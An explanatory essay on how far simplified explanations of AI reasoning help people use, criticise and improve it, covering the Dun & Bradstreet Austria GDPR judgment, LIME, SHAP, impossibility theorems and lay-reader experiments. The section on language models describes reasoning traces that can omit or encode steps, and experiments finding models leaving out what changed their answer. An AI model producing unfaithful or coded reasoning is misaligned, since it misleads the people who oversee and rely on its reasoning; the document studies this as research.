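# How far simplified explanations let people understand, criticise and improve AI reasoning

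## What a simplified explanation is, and three things people want from it

An AI system reaches its answers through more arithmetic than anyone can follow, so people who have to use an answer, check it or correct the system work from something shorter. A simplified explanation is an account of an AI system's reasoning that leaves out or changes part of the reasoning so that a person can follow the account. It may be a summary, a comparison, a list of reasons or a few sentences about the system's internal workings. Companies attach simplified explanations to their products, and the law requires them in some settings.

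The clearest legal statement is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment of 27 February 2025 on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her creditworthiness insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. A Vienna court saw clear indications that the profiling behind the refusal had reached the opposite result.

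That court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the company had to disclose. The referring court's own expert wanted CK to receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her on each factor and the intervals behind those values, and a year of scores so that she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice held instead that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". A complex formula or a detailed description of every computing step does not meet that duty, because a layperson could not follow it. For credit profiling, a court could find it enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that pleads trade secrets must show the material to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the customer sees.

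The explanation has to be short, and it has to describe the real procedure. If the discrepancy in CK's case proved genuine, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how the actual profiling had reached its result. According to the Court, the purpose of the explanation is to let CK state her view and contest the decision. The judges did not have to settle the empirical question of whether a short explanation can achieve this. The GDPR right covers decisions taken solely by automated means. From 20 November 2026, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive extends a similar right to credit assessments that merely involve automated processing, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog essay.

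### What happens inside a language model

A credit score may depend on a few factors, such as age and address. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are much harder to describe. A language model continues text by taking in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computing the next one, adding it to the end and repeating the process with the longer sequence. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) expresses this step as S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k)), where M is the model, S(k) is the text so far and ⊕ appends the new token. To produce each token, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Most of the computation takes place in these numbers, which nobody can read directly.

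Many current models write a long text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. It improves the answers and looks like a person thinking on paper. Levy and colleagues explain its role by imagining someone working on a whiteboard problem whose memory resets every ten seconds. Between resets, they can read the board and add one word. They would note intermediate results, do some sums in their head, and perhaps use abbreviations that only they understand. An outsider reading the board could miss some steps and misread others.

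A small calculation shows how a trace can be incomplete or coded. The Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems, begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from the earlier ones. For example, 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. The program needs the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 to get to 42, but the list does not contain the rule for combining the numbers. Another program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 instead, subtract ten from each number before using it, and get the same answer. A reader who took those numbers at face value would be misled. These examples show only that such traces are possible. It takes experiments to find out how far real traces have these problems, and some have found models omitting something that had changed their answer.

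### The main forms

Many commercial products show a trace summary, a shortened version of the reasoning trace, instead of the trace itself. Experiments with lay readers have found that these summaries raise trust. A summary can misreport the trace, and even an accurate one will lack anything important that the trace left out.

A post-hoc explanation is a justification written after the answer, either by the model that gave the answer or by another one. It may have little to do with how the model reached the answer. For example, developers can train a separate program on explanations written by people, and it will then produce the kind of explanation people write, however the first model reached its answer.

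Lenders usually give a list of main factors. In the United States, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders to give specific reasons when they turn someone down. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had read this to mean that a lender could not use a model's complexity as an excuse for failing to explain a decision. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the statutory duty remains, and a Colorado statute will require explanations of consequential automated decisions from January 2027. For text, the list is often a heat map that colours words by their supposed weight in the answer. The Court of Justice suggested a similar kind of explanation, a statement of what would have changed the result.

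The whiteboard is an analogy, and it is inexact in places. For instance, real models store earlier calculations to save time, so they do not lose all memory as the analogy suggests. This does not affect the analogy's point, because the model could recompute everything in the store from the text.

Researchers have also begun to use tools that turn a model's activations into plain-language readings, such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news." *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that this reading, though highly plausible, could still be wrong about the model. A reading may also be informative overall but contain a specific false statement, called a confabulation.

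### Faithful, plausible, sound and complete

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer, and plausible if readers find it convincing. This form of the distinction comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), and recent surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) apply it to language models. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome, since it would mislead the judge about the basis of a legal decision.

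Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting the words that a heat map marks as important and checking whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that these tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation is an approximation that loses information, and a critic can always find some input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task.

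Two further terms help to describe how an explanation falls short. It is sound if everything in it is true of the model, and complete if it covers everything that matters to the model's output. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) glosses soundness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth". Suppose a lender's model uses income, debts and postcode. A letter that mentions only income and debts is sound but incomplete. A letter that lists all three factors and claims they count equally, when postcode dominates, covers the ground and is unsound. (Usage varies a little: *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) measures completeness by how well an explanation carries over to other cases.)

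It is not obvious whether unsound or incomplete explanations do more damage. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too much, too little, or just right?*, varied the soundness and completeness of explanations of a recommender system. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that people formed the most accurate picture of the system when its explanations were both sound and complete, though the balance between effort and benefit was worse. Completeness helped more than soundness did. Participants liked sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification, while complete but unsound ones lowered their trust. This was a qualitative study of a low-stakes system, so the ranking may not carry over to a credit refusal or a medical diagnosis. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*,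 told designers to make explanations sound and complete without overwhelming people, but these rules conflict when the system is large.

### Use, critique and improvement

People want explanations for different purposes, and success at one purpose is weak evidence of success at another.

People most often want a simplified explanation so they can use an AI system well, and the test is whether they make better decisions with it. Researchers show participants a set of cases with the AI's answers, some of them wrong, and count how many of the participants' final decisions are correct. The explanation should get credit only for what it adds to the answer alone. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore describes an experiment that reveals the AI's prediction and its explanation at separate stages.

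*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that high ratings of trust do not show that people rely on a system appropriately. The experiments also differed in their objective measures. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance (accepting a wrong AI answer) and only eight reported the opposite fault, rejecting a correct one. Most had participants decide alone first and then revise after seeing the AI's advice, which lets researchers distinguish people who recognised good advice from people who happened to agree with it. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices.

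To criticise reasoning, a reader must do more than make a good decision. They must find the error and say where it is. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out a way to score this. A test text mixes unsupported statements with true ones, and the examiner counts both the unsupported statements that the reader corrects and the true ones that the reader wrongly changes. Without the second count, someone who rewrote every line would get full marks. Researchers need to know where the errors are to score critique this way, so they often insert errors on purpose, which are called planted flaws.

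To test whether an explanation helps people improve AI reasoning, someone must first act on it. A repaired model should then make fewer errors on cases not used in the repair, and a revised argument should no longer have the gap it was meant to fix. A fair test also needs a comparison group that attempts the same repair without the explanation, because skilled people fix many faults without help.

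Jacovi and Goldberg invented an example of an explanation that serves one of these purposes but not the others. A heat map highlights random meaningful words when the AI is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers whose maps highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. But every map would misrepresent how the model reached its answer. A reader who wanted to criticise the reasoning would look for faults in words that played no special part in it, and an engineer would try to repair the wrong thing.

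Some researchers test understanding directly by asking people to use an explanation to predict what the model will do on a different input. This is a useful intermediate check, but a person might predict a model's mistakes perfectly without recognising them as mistakes.

### Why a gain in accuracy need not be a gain in judgement

The most common measure of use is the accuracy of people's final decisions. Accuracy can rise because people get better at telling a system's right answers from its wrong ones, or because they accept more of its answers, right or wrong. The term "discrimination" refers to the first of these, and means how much more often people accept the system's right answers than its wrong ones.

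An invented example shows the difference. People use an AI's answers in a yes/no task, so rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one. Without an explanation, they accept 80% of the AI's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Explanation A raises these figures to 90% and 60%. Explanation B changes them to 85% and 30%. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, and people accept a share R of its right answers and W of its wrong ones, the share of correct decisions is p × R + (1 − p) × (1 − W).

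| | Accept right answers | Accept wrong answers | Discrimination (percentage points) | Correct decisions, AI right 80% of the time | Correct decisions, AI right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 50% | 30 | 74% | 62% |
| Explanation A | 90% | 60% | 30 | 80% | 60% |
| Explanation B | 85% | 30% | 55 | 82% | 76% |

With the better AI, explanation A raises accuracy by six points without making people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They accept ten points more of the right answers and ten points more of the wrong ones, and they gain because most of the answers are right. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would also score 80%. When the AI is right only 40% of the time, the same change in behaviour lowers accuracy by two points. Explanation B helps in both settings, since people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.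 An experiment that used only the better AI would find the two explanations two points apart and miss most of the difference between them.

The share of AI answers that people accept is also a poor guide to how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates the highest and lowest accuracy possible when an AI is right two-thirds of the time and users follow it two-thirds of the time. Users reach 100% if they override the AI exactly when it is wrong, and 33.3% if they override only correct answers.

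Signal detection theory, a statistical method for studying how people tell signal from noise, separates the two effects more formally. It converts both acceptance rates to a normal scale and measures discrimination by the difference between them, written d′. A second figure, the criterion, measures the general readiness to accept. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that designers who look only at accuracy and agreement will miss a shift in that readiness. In the invented example, d′ is 0.84 without an explanation, 1.03 with A and 1.56 with B. The ranking is the same as on the plain difference, though A does slightly better here because the normal scale gives more weight to changes near 100%.

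Real users are poor at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgement, people switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and about 20% of the time if it was wrong, a gap of only 14 points. Four of the datasets also included explanations, in 16 different versions, but these brought no clear overall improvement in people's ability to tell good advice from bad. Those four datasets date from 2019 to 2024 and cover skin cancer and online reviews, so they don't show how well people would do with the long written reasoning of current language models.

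## What theory says a short account must lose, and what it can keep

One common way to list the main factors is to fit a simple model, called a local surrogate, to the complex model's behaviour near a single case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced an influential version, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To explain how a program classified a piece of text, LIME makes many copies of the text, deletes some words from each, and has the program classify every copy. It then fits the results with a weighted sum in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount. For images, LIME greys out patches instead.

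LIME picks the explanation ξ(x) for a case x by solving

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the complex model, G is a family of simple models, and g is a candidate from that family. LIME returns the candidate with the lowest total. The first term, L, measures misfit near the case:

L = Σ π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each z is an altered copy, and z′ records which words it still contains. The weight π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, so the fit matters most for the copies most like the original. The number σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. The second term, Ω, penalises complexity. For text it is zero up to K words and infinite beyond that, so the explanation never lists more than K words.

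The explanation depends on σ and K, which the person running LIME chooses. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model, so they aim for faithfulness near the case. Even this can fail, because no set of patches will explain why a model classes sepia photographs as "retro", and a model's behaviour may change so abruptly near the case that no weighted sum fits it. LIME can measure how badly its explanation fits the model on the altered copies, which gives some warning.

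### A fault that the average hides

Suppose a lender's model approves everyone who earns above a threshold, except that it rejects every applicant from one postcode. Of 10,000 applicants, 200 live there, and 60% of applicants earn enough, both inside the postcode and outside it. Someone sums up the model as "it approves anyone who earns enough". This summary hides the one fault worth finding, the rejection of everyone from that postcode. It predicts the wrong decision only for the 120 residents who earn enough, so it is 98.8% accurate overall but 40% accurate for residents of the postcode.

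An auditor who compared the account with 50 randomly chosen decisions would have a 55% chance of finding no mismatch. The auditor would need to check about 250 decisions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and could easily dismiss a single mismatch as noise.

LIME reveals the fault only in some applicants' cases. For a high earner who lives elsewhere, lowering the income changes the decision, while swapping the postcode for another applicant's changes it only about 2% of the time. Income gets a weight close to 1 and postcode a weight of at most 0.02, so a one-factor explanation mentions only income. For a high earner in the rejected postcode, the postcode gets nearly all the weight, which reveals the fault. For a low earner in that postcode, changing either factor alone leaves the rejection in place, so a weighted sum fitted close to the case gives almost no weight to either, although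 each is enough for a rejection. Only 120 of the 10,000 explanations would point clearly to the postcode.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) distinguishes two measures of error. Expected error is the average disagreement between the explanation and the model over the cases that occur in practice. Worst-case error is the largest disagreement on any input. The average can never exceed the worst case, so a guarantee about the worst case also covers the average, but the reverse does not hold. If a wrong prediction counts as an error of 1, the expected error in this example is 0.012 and the worst-case error is 1. An explanation that agrees with a model 99% of the time can be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 1% of cases.

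### What the theorems rule out

Rao also proves that an explanation much simpler than the model it explains must be wrong on at least one input. The proof measures complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces the model's behaviour. An explanation that matched the model on every input would also reproduce that behaviour, so its program could not be shorter than the shortest one that does.

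The theorem does not establish which input that is, how many there are, or whether they matter. It treats an explanation as a replacement for the model that returns an output for any input, and few of the explanations people receive are like that. Kolmogorov complexity also cannot be computed in general, so nobody can use the theorem to find out how much a given model could shrink without loss. Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can follow and negligible error. But Rao also shows that an explanation valid only in a limited region can be much simpler than one that covers every input. A legal requirement to explain one decision, such as the Court of Justice imposed in CK's case, therefore avoids much of this conflict.

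Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in the quality of the model. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to recompute the model's output probabilities to any precision. They prove that four things cannot all hold together: a complex environment, good performance, a short explanation and complete faithfulness. Leaving out a small logarithmic term and a constant, their inequality is

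−log Q(y | x) + length of explanation ≥ C(y | x)

Q(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the output y for the input x, so the first term is small when the model predicts well. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The proof uses the fact that a faithful explanation, together with a code that picks out y from the probabilities, describes y. If y has no short description, either the explanation or the code must be long.

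This limit is much weaker for short answers. A program can always print the answer, so C(y | x) is never much more than the length of y. That can be a lot of information for an essay or an image, but it is very little for "approve" or "reject", so the inequality hardly restricts explanations of such answers. Suzuki and Wang also note that nobody can calculate the complexity of a real environment. They infer that it is high for language because, for a long time, no small program wrote well. Their proof covers only complete faithfulness, so it does not rule out short explanations of the part of a model's behaviour that matters for a given use.

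*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) contains a more damaging result for lists of factors. A feature attribution gives each input factor a number for its share in the output. In two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, these numbers add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output on a set of comparison cases. The paper calls this property completeness, a narrower sense of the word than "covers everything that matters". Both methods are also linear, meaning that if the factors do not interact, each gets the number it would get on its own.

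This problem occurs even with one factor. Suppose two credit models use only income, and both give an applicant a score of 70 when the average is 50. Income gets +20 in both. But near this applicant's income, the score rises with income in one model and falls in the other. The applicant therefore cannot learn from the +20 whether earning more would help.

The general theorem applies to any two behaviours a user might want to tell apart near a case, such as rising and falling. The user's success rate for each behaviour is how often they identify it correctly in the least favourable model that has it. With any complete and linear method, the two rates add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The theorem assumes that the factor can vary continuously around the case, that the comparison cases include values outside that neighbourhood, and that the class of possible models is rich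 enough to join any local behaviour to straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size meet the last condition.

The theorem concerns the least favourable models, so it leaves open that some SHAP charts are useful, but a user who has only the chart cannot tell whether it is misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tables of data and three image collections, and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler local methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tables but not on the images.

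The theorem does not rule out every way of learning how a model behaves. If the model is itself a weighted sum, the methods recover its behaviour exactly. For very small changes to the input, the model's slope at the case correctly shows how the output will change. A user can also skip attribution and run the model many times. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to tell whether ten input features affect the output, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided the output cannot change too fast. In the lender's case, a tester who knew which postcode to try would need only two runs.

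Correlated features, which rise and fall together, cause a separate problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single features fails even for very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features, though attribution to whole groups can still work. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), whose proofs have been checked by computer, shows that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose income and monthly spending are correlated, and a lender's retrained model relies on spending where the old one relied on income, with equal accuracy. A faithful ranking must swap the two features, a stable ranking is wrong about one of the versions, and a ranking that places them equally is incomplete. Grouping the two as "financial means" loses detail that the data could not support anyway.

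### Answers that are easier to check than to find

None of these results prevents a short explanation from showing that an answer is correct. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve individual decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Their main example is a maze. An AI says that a route to the exit exists and draws it. Finding the route may take a long search, but anyone can follow the drawn line and see whether it crosses a wall. Computer scientists call evidence that makes an answer quick to check a "certificate". For example, colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no linked points match can be very hard, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each link once.

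A certificate, meaning an explanation that lets people check an answer, can make even a poor AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who solves 80% of problems alone and has an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the explanations let this person recognise every correct answer, they can accept those and solve the rest themselves, for an expected accuracy of 10% + 90% × 80% = 82%. They don't need to know how the AI found its answers, and a faithful explanation, such as the full list of weights in a large model, may not help them.

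Many certificates can show that a claim is true but not that it is false. For example, a drawn route that runs through a wall does not show that the maze has no exit. Showing that a route is the shortest is also harder than showing that it reaches an exit, because the reader would have to know about the alternatives. Fok and Weld conjecture that, in a maze with three exits, drawing the shortest route to each would be enough to help people choose the nearest. But the reader would still have to trust that each route is the shortest to its exit.

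If two applications differ only in postcode and the model approves one and rejects the other, they prove that the model uses postcode, and anyone can check this by rerunning them. However, no single pair can prove that the model doesn't use postcode.

A reader can check an AI's reasoning without repeating the search for the answer when the answer comes with something they can test. For example, a quotation from a trusted source can settle where someone was born. A reader can check a worked calculation if they can redo the step from each line to the next, and a program can check a formal proof. If a summary leaves out some of the lines, the reader can no longer check the reasoning this way, even if the summary reports the rest correctly. The reader also needs to know what a correct solution looks like.

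Most tasks in research on explanations lack this form. A film review can contain several enthusiastic sentences and still be negative overall, so highlighting those sentences does not establish that it is positive. No list of factors can verify a forecast that someone will reoffend, because the outcome depends partly on things that nobody has recorded or that have not happened yet. Explanations can sometimes expose a gross error in such tasks, such as a cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. But a model can be wrong for reasons that look sensible. It can also reach a correct answer for bad reasons, and a reader who rejects those reasons may also reject the answer.

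Fok and Weld sort 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. Only three of the other 24 showed the same gain, and in those three, people also achieved it when they saw just the AI's answer and stated confidence, without the explanation. This pattern suggests that verification matters but doesn't test it, because Fok and Weld classified the results themselves after they were published. They also limit their claim to single decisions. A faithful explanation that doesn't help people verify an answer might still help an engineer debug the model or an auditor judge how it will behave elsewhere.

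### Rationalisation or idealisation

Certificates cover only some answers. For the rest, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a partly false account can give any real understanding of a model.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that simplified explanations of black box models "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell when. An explanation can also make the same predictions as the model but base them on different factors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS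 of depending on race. Rudin argues that this did not follow, because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that never used race could produce a similar pattern.

Rudin's remedy is to use models simple enough to read from the start. A three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. This approach works well for tables of meaningful data, and anyone reading such a model would see the postcode rule. It helps much less with language models, because no equally capable model is simple enough for a person to read through.

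The claim that explanations must be wrong is also too broad, because it applies only to an explanation that stands in for the whole model. "The model rejects everyone from this postcode" is true of the lender's model but leaves out the income rule, so it is sound but incomplete. Rudin separately objects that such explanations can leave out too much to be useful. A heat map showing which parts of an image a classifier uses may be almost identical for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", so it doesn't explain either classification.

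Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that surrogates such as LIME compute something different from the model and sometimes give different outputs, but argues that they can still give understanding. Science relies on idealisations, which are deliberate distortions. Students who learn Newton's mechanics understand a good deal about why things fall, although the theory is strictly false. Fleisher draws on Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik to treat understanding as a matter of degree, and ties it to the ability to use information about causes. For example, LIME showed people that a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They could then foresee that it would fail on other pictures, without knowing how it computed anything. *Idealization and Explainable AI*, a shorter paper making the same case, limits the claim to explanation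 models that succeed "when things go well".

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, adopts an account of idealisation in which a model may distort only things that make no difference to what it is meant to explain. The ideal gas law, for example, assumes that gas particles do not interact. At low pressure and high temperature the interactions make almost no difference, so the false assumption helps physicists see what does. In 2021, by contrast, the Dutch health institute RIVM modelled nitrogen pollution as if nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This saved computation but put too much of the blame on farms. Readers also have to know where the distortions are. Physicists generally know this, but most people who receive an explanation of an AI decision do not.

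Sullivan turns the first condition into a test. The model's decision should stay the same when the factors that an explanation treats as irrelevant are removed from the input. LIME and SHAP may fail this test, since other researchers have built models on which both methods hide the factor that matters most.

"It decides on income" passes this test for a high earner outside the rejected postcode and fails it for a high earner inside. It is a good idealisation for estimating how many loans the lender will approve next month, where the error is about one percentage point, but a bad one for finding unfair treatment, because it leaves out the postcode rule. Fleisher's defence therefore holds for some purposes and not others, and it is hardest to apply to criticism. Physicists know when the gas law breaks down because they have compared it with more exact equations. A critic looking for unknown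 faults does not yet know which omissions matter, and cannot tell from a short explanation unless someone has compared it with the full model.

Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, propose that AI systems include a separate explanatory model alongside the working one. Developers would state what the explanatory model covers and compare the two models' predictions across that range. They would set a limit on acceptable disagreement, check particular groups and borderline cases, tell users where the explanatory model is unreliable, and repeat the checks when the working model changes. Zhu and colleagues advise against this design where a readable working model would be enough, and warn that readers may mistake the explanatory model for the real mechanism. They have not tested the design with users.

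For the lender, a check by postcode would expose the fault, since agreement falls from 98.8% overall to 40% in one place, but someone has to decide to run that check. With ten factors of ten values each, there are 100 groups to check one factor at a time, 4,500 for pairs and 120,000 for combinations of three. A fault that affects only people with a particular combination of age, occupation and address could pass every check the developers thought to run.

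## Experiments with lay readers: summaries, reasoning traces, analogies and plain language

How much harm an omission does depends partly on how readers use the explanation. Researchers usually study this online, with paid members of the public.

### Full traces and trace summaries

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested the formats that chatbots commonly use. In the study, 559 people in the United States solved ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. One problem asked which of five statements was most nearly parallel to Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. A chatbot appeared beside each problem, and participants had to consult it at least once before answering. One group saw only the AI's answer. Another saw a short summary of the AI's reasoning and the answer. The third saw the full reasoning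 trace first and could then press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the AI was right half the time, so anyone who copied every answer would score five out of ten.

| | Answer only | Trace summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Average overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
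| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Fernandes and colleagues predicted that both summaries and full traces would raise scores. Summaries did not change scores, but they raised trust by about a fifth of a point, and participants rated the chatbot as more interesting and exciting. A company that judged its trace summaries by user ratings alone would therefore conclude that they worked. The effect of summaries is the firmest result in the study, because both groups in that comparison used the same model, GPT-5.

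Participants who saw full traces solved about 0.7 fewer problems than those who saw only answers, but the cause is unclear. GPT-5's full traces are not available, so the researchers used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, for this group. Both models scored five out of ten on these problems, but they may differ in style and in the kinds of mistake they make. The full-trace group was also the only one that had to press a button to see the answer. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have helped by giving people time to reach their own view first, but it also let them move on without seeing the answer. The experiment shows that one model's traces, presented in one way, led to lower scores than another model's answers alone. To find out whether length or detail lowered the scores, researchers would have to compare a model's trace with a summary of that trace.

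Everyone overestimated their own score, even though an exact estimate earned a bonus of 40 pence. Estimates barely correlated with actual scores, at about 0.1 or less in each group. On individual problems, their confidence was only five to seven percentage points higher when they were right than when they were wrong, and neither summaries nor traces widened that gap. People who said they monitored and evaluated their own thinking while using AI overestimated slightly more than others. Since everyone in the study used an AI, it cannot show how much of the overconfidence came from using one.

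Participants' comments suggest why the extra text had so little effect. About 35% of the full-trace group and 28% of the summary group treated the chatbot as their main source of answers. Only 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group worked out an answer first and compared it with the AI's. One of them wrote, "When I disagreed with the model, I checked its reasoning against my own." Another tenth of the full-trace group found the traces too long or confusing, and some asked the chatbot to shorten them, which gave them roughly what the summary group had.

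### Arguments for an answer, and arguments on both sides

A total score does not show how well people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured this ability, called discrimination, directly in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave 125 high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but most could not solve the problems. Each person judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

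The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the full reasoning trace from DeepSeek R1 (the model that produced the answers), a summary of that trace, a post-hoc explanation arguing that the answer was right, or a post-hoc explanation arguing for and against it. Other models wrote the summaries and post-hoc explanations.

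| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the for-and-against format helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not support this. Full traces helped just as much, raising acceptance of right answers by about 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones. The for-and-against format raised acceptance of right answers by seven points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by seven. Only one-sided explanations raised acceptance of both, and they raised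 it more for right answers.

The paper measures "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was 47% for people who saw no explanation and between 41% and 44% for everyone else. The case for giving both sides is therefore narrower than the paper presents it. People shown both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, which matters most where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than missing a right one.

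Even this is uncertain, because each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements. If those judgements were independent, the margin of error on a comparison of two groups' discrimination would be about plus or minus 19 points, which is larger than the biggest difference in the table (15 points).

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, but their judgments were a poor guide to where the explanation came from. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which another model had written afterwards, compared with 57% of the traces, the only texts the answering model had written while working out its answer.

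The published percentages can be used to work out how often people accepted an answer when they did and did not find a text helpful. People who found a trace helpful accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones, while those who did not accepted 53% and 22%. People were thus much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they did not find the trace helpful. The pattern was reversed for the arguments for and against. People who found them helpful accepted 73% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, while those who did not accepted about half of each. These subgroups are small, and people rated the texts after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion. Still, the contrast is the study's best evidence that arguments on both sides work differently from a trace.

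Explanations made the most difference when participants thought they might solve a problem given more time. In those cases, 47% of judgements were correct with the answer alone, 52% with a trace summary and between 61% and 64% with the other formats. When participants said they could not solve the problem, 47% were correct with the answer alone and between 51% and 59% with an explanation. When participants said they knew the answer at once, 80% were correct with the answer alone, and no explanation format improved on that.

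### Explanations beside the evidence

Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people who could not check the answers, but participants in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) could consult an AI's sources. The study asked 208 people to assess the AI's verdicts on eight claims from professional fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The AI labelled each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of its verdicts were wrong. The two documents on which it had based each verdict were one click away on the same screen.

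A control group saw only the AI's verdict and the percentage. A second group also read an explanation of the verdict, which summarised the documents. A third also read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which showed where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim. For each claim, participants chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

The explanations made no reliable difference to these choices. Across all groups, people used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The gap between these rates was 39 points with explanations of uncertainty, 37 with explanations of the verdict and 37 with neither. These gaps are much larger than any group's on the engineering problems, but the two tasks differ in too many ways to show that the documents caused the improvement.

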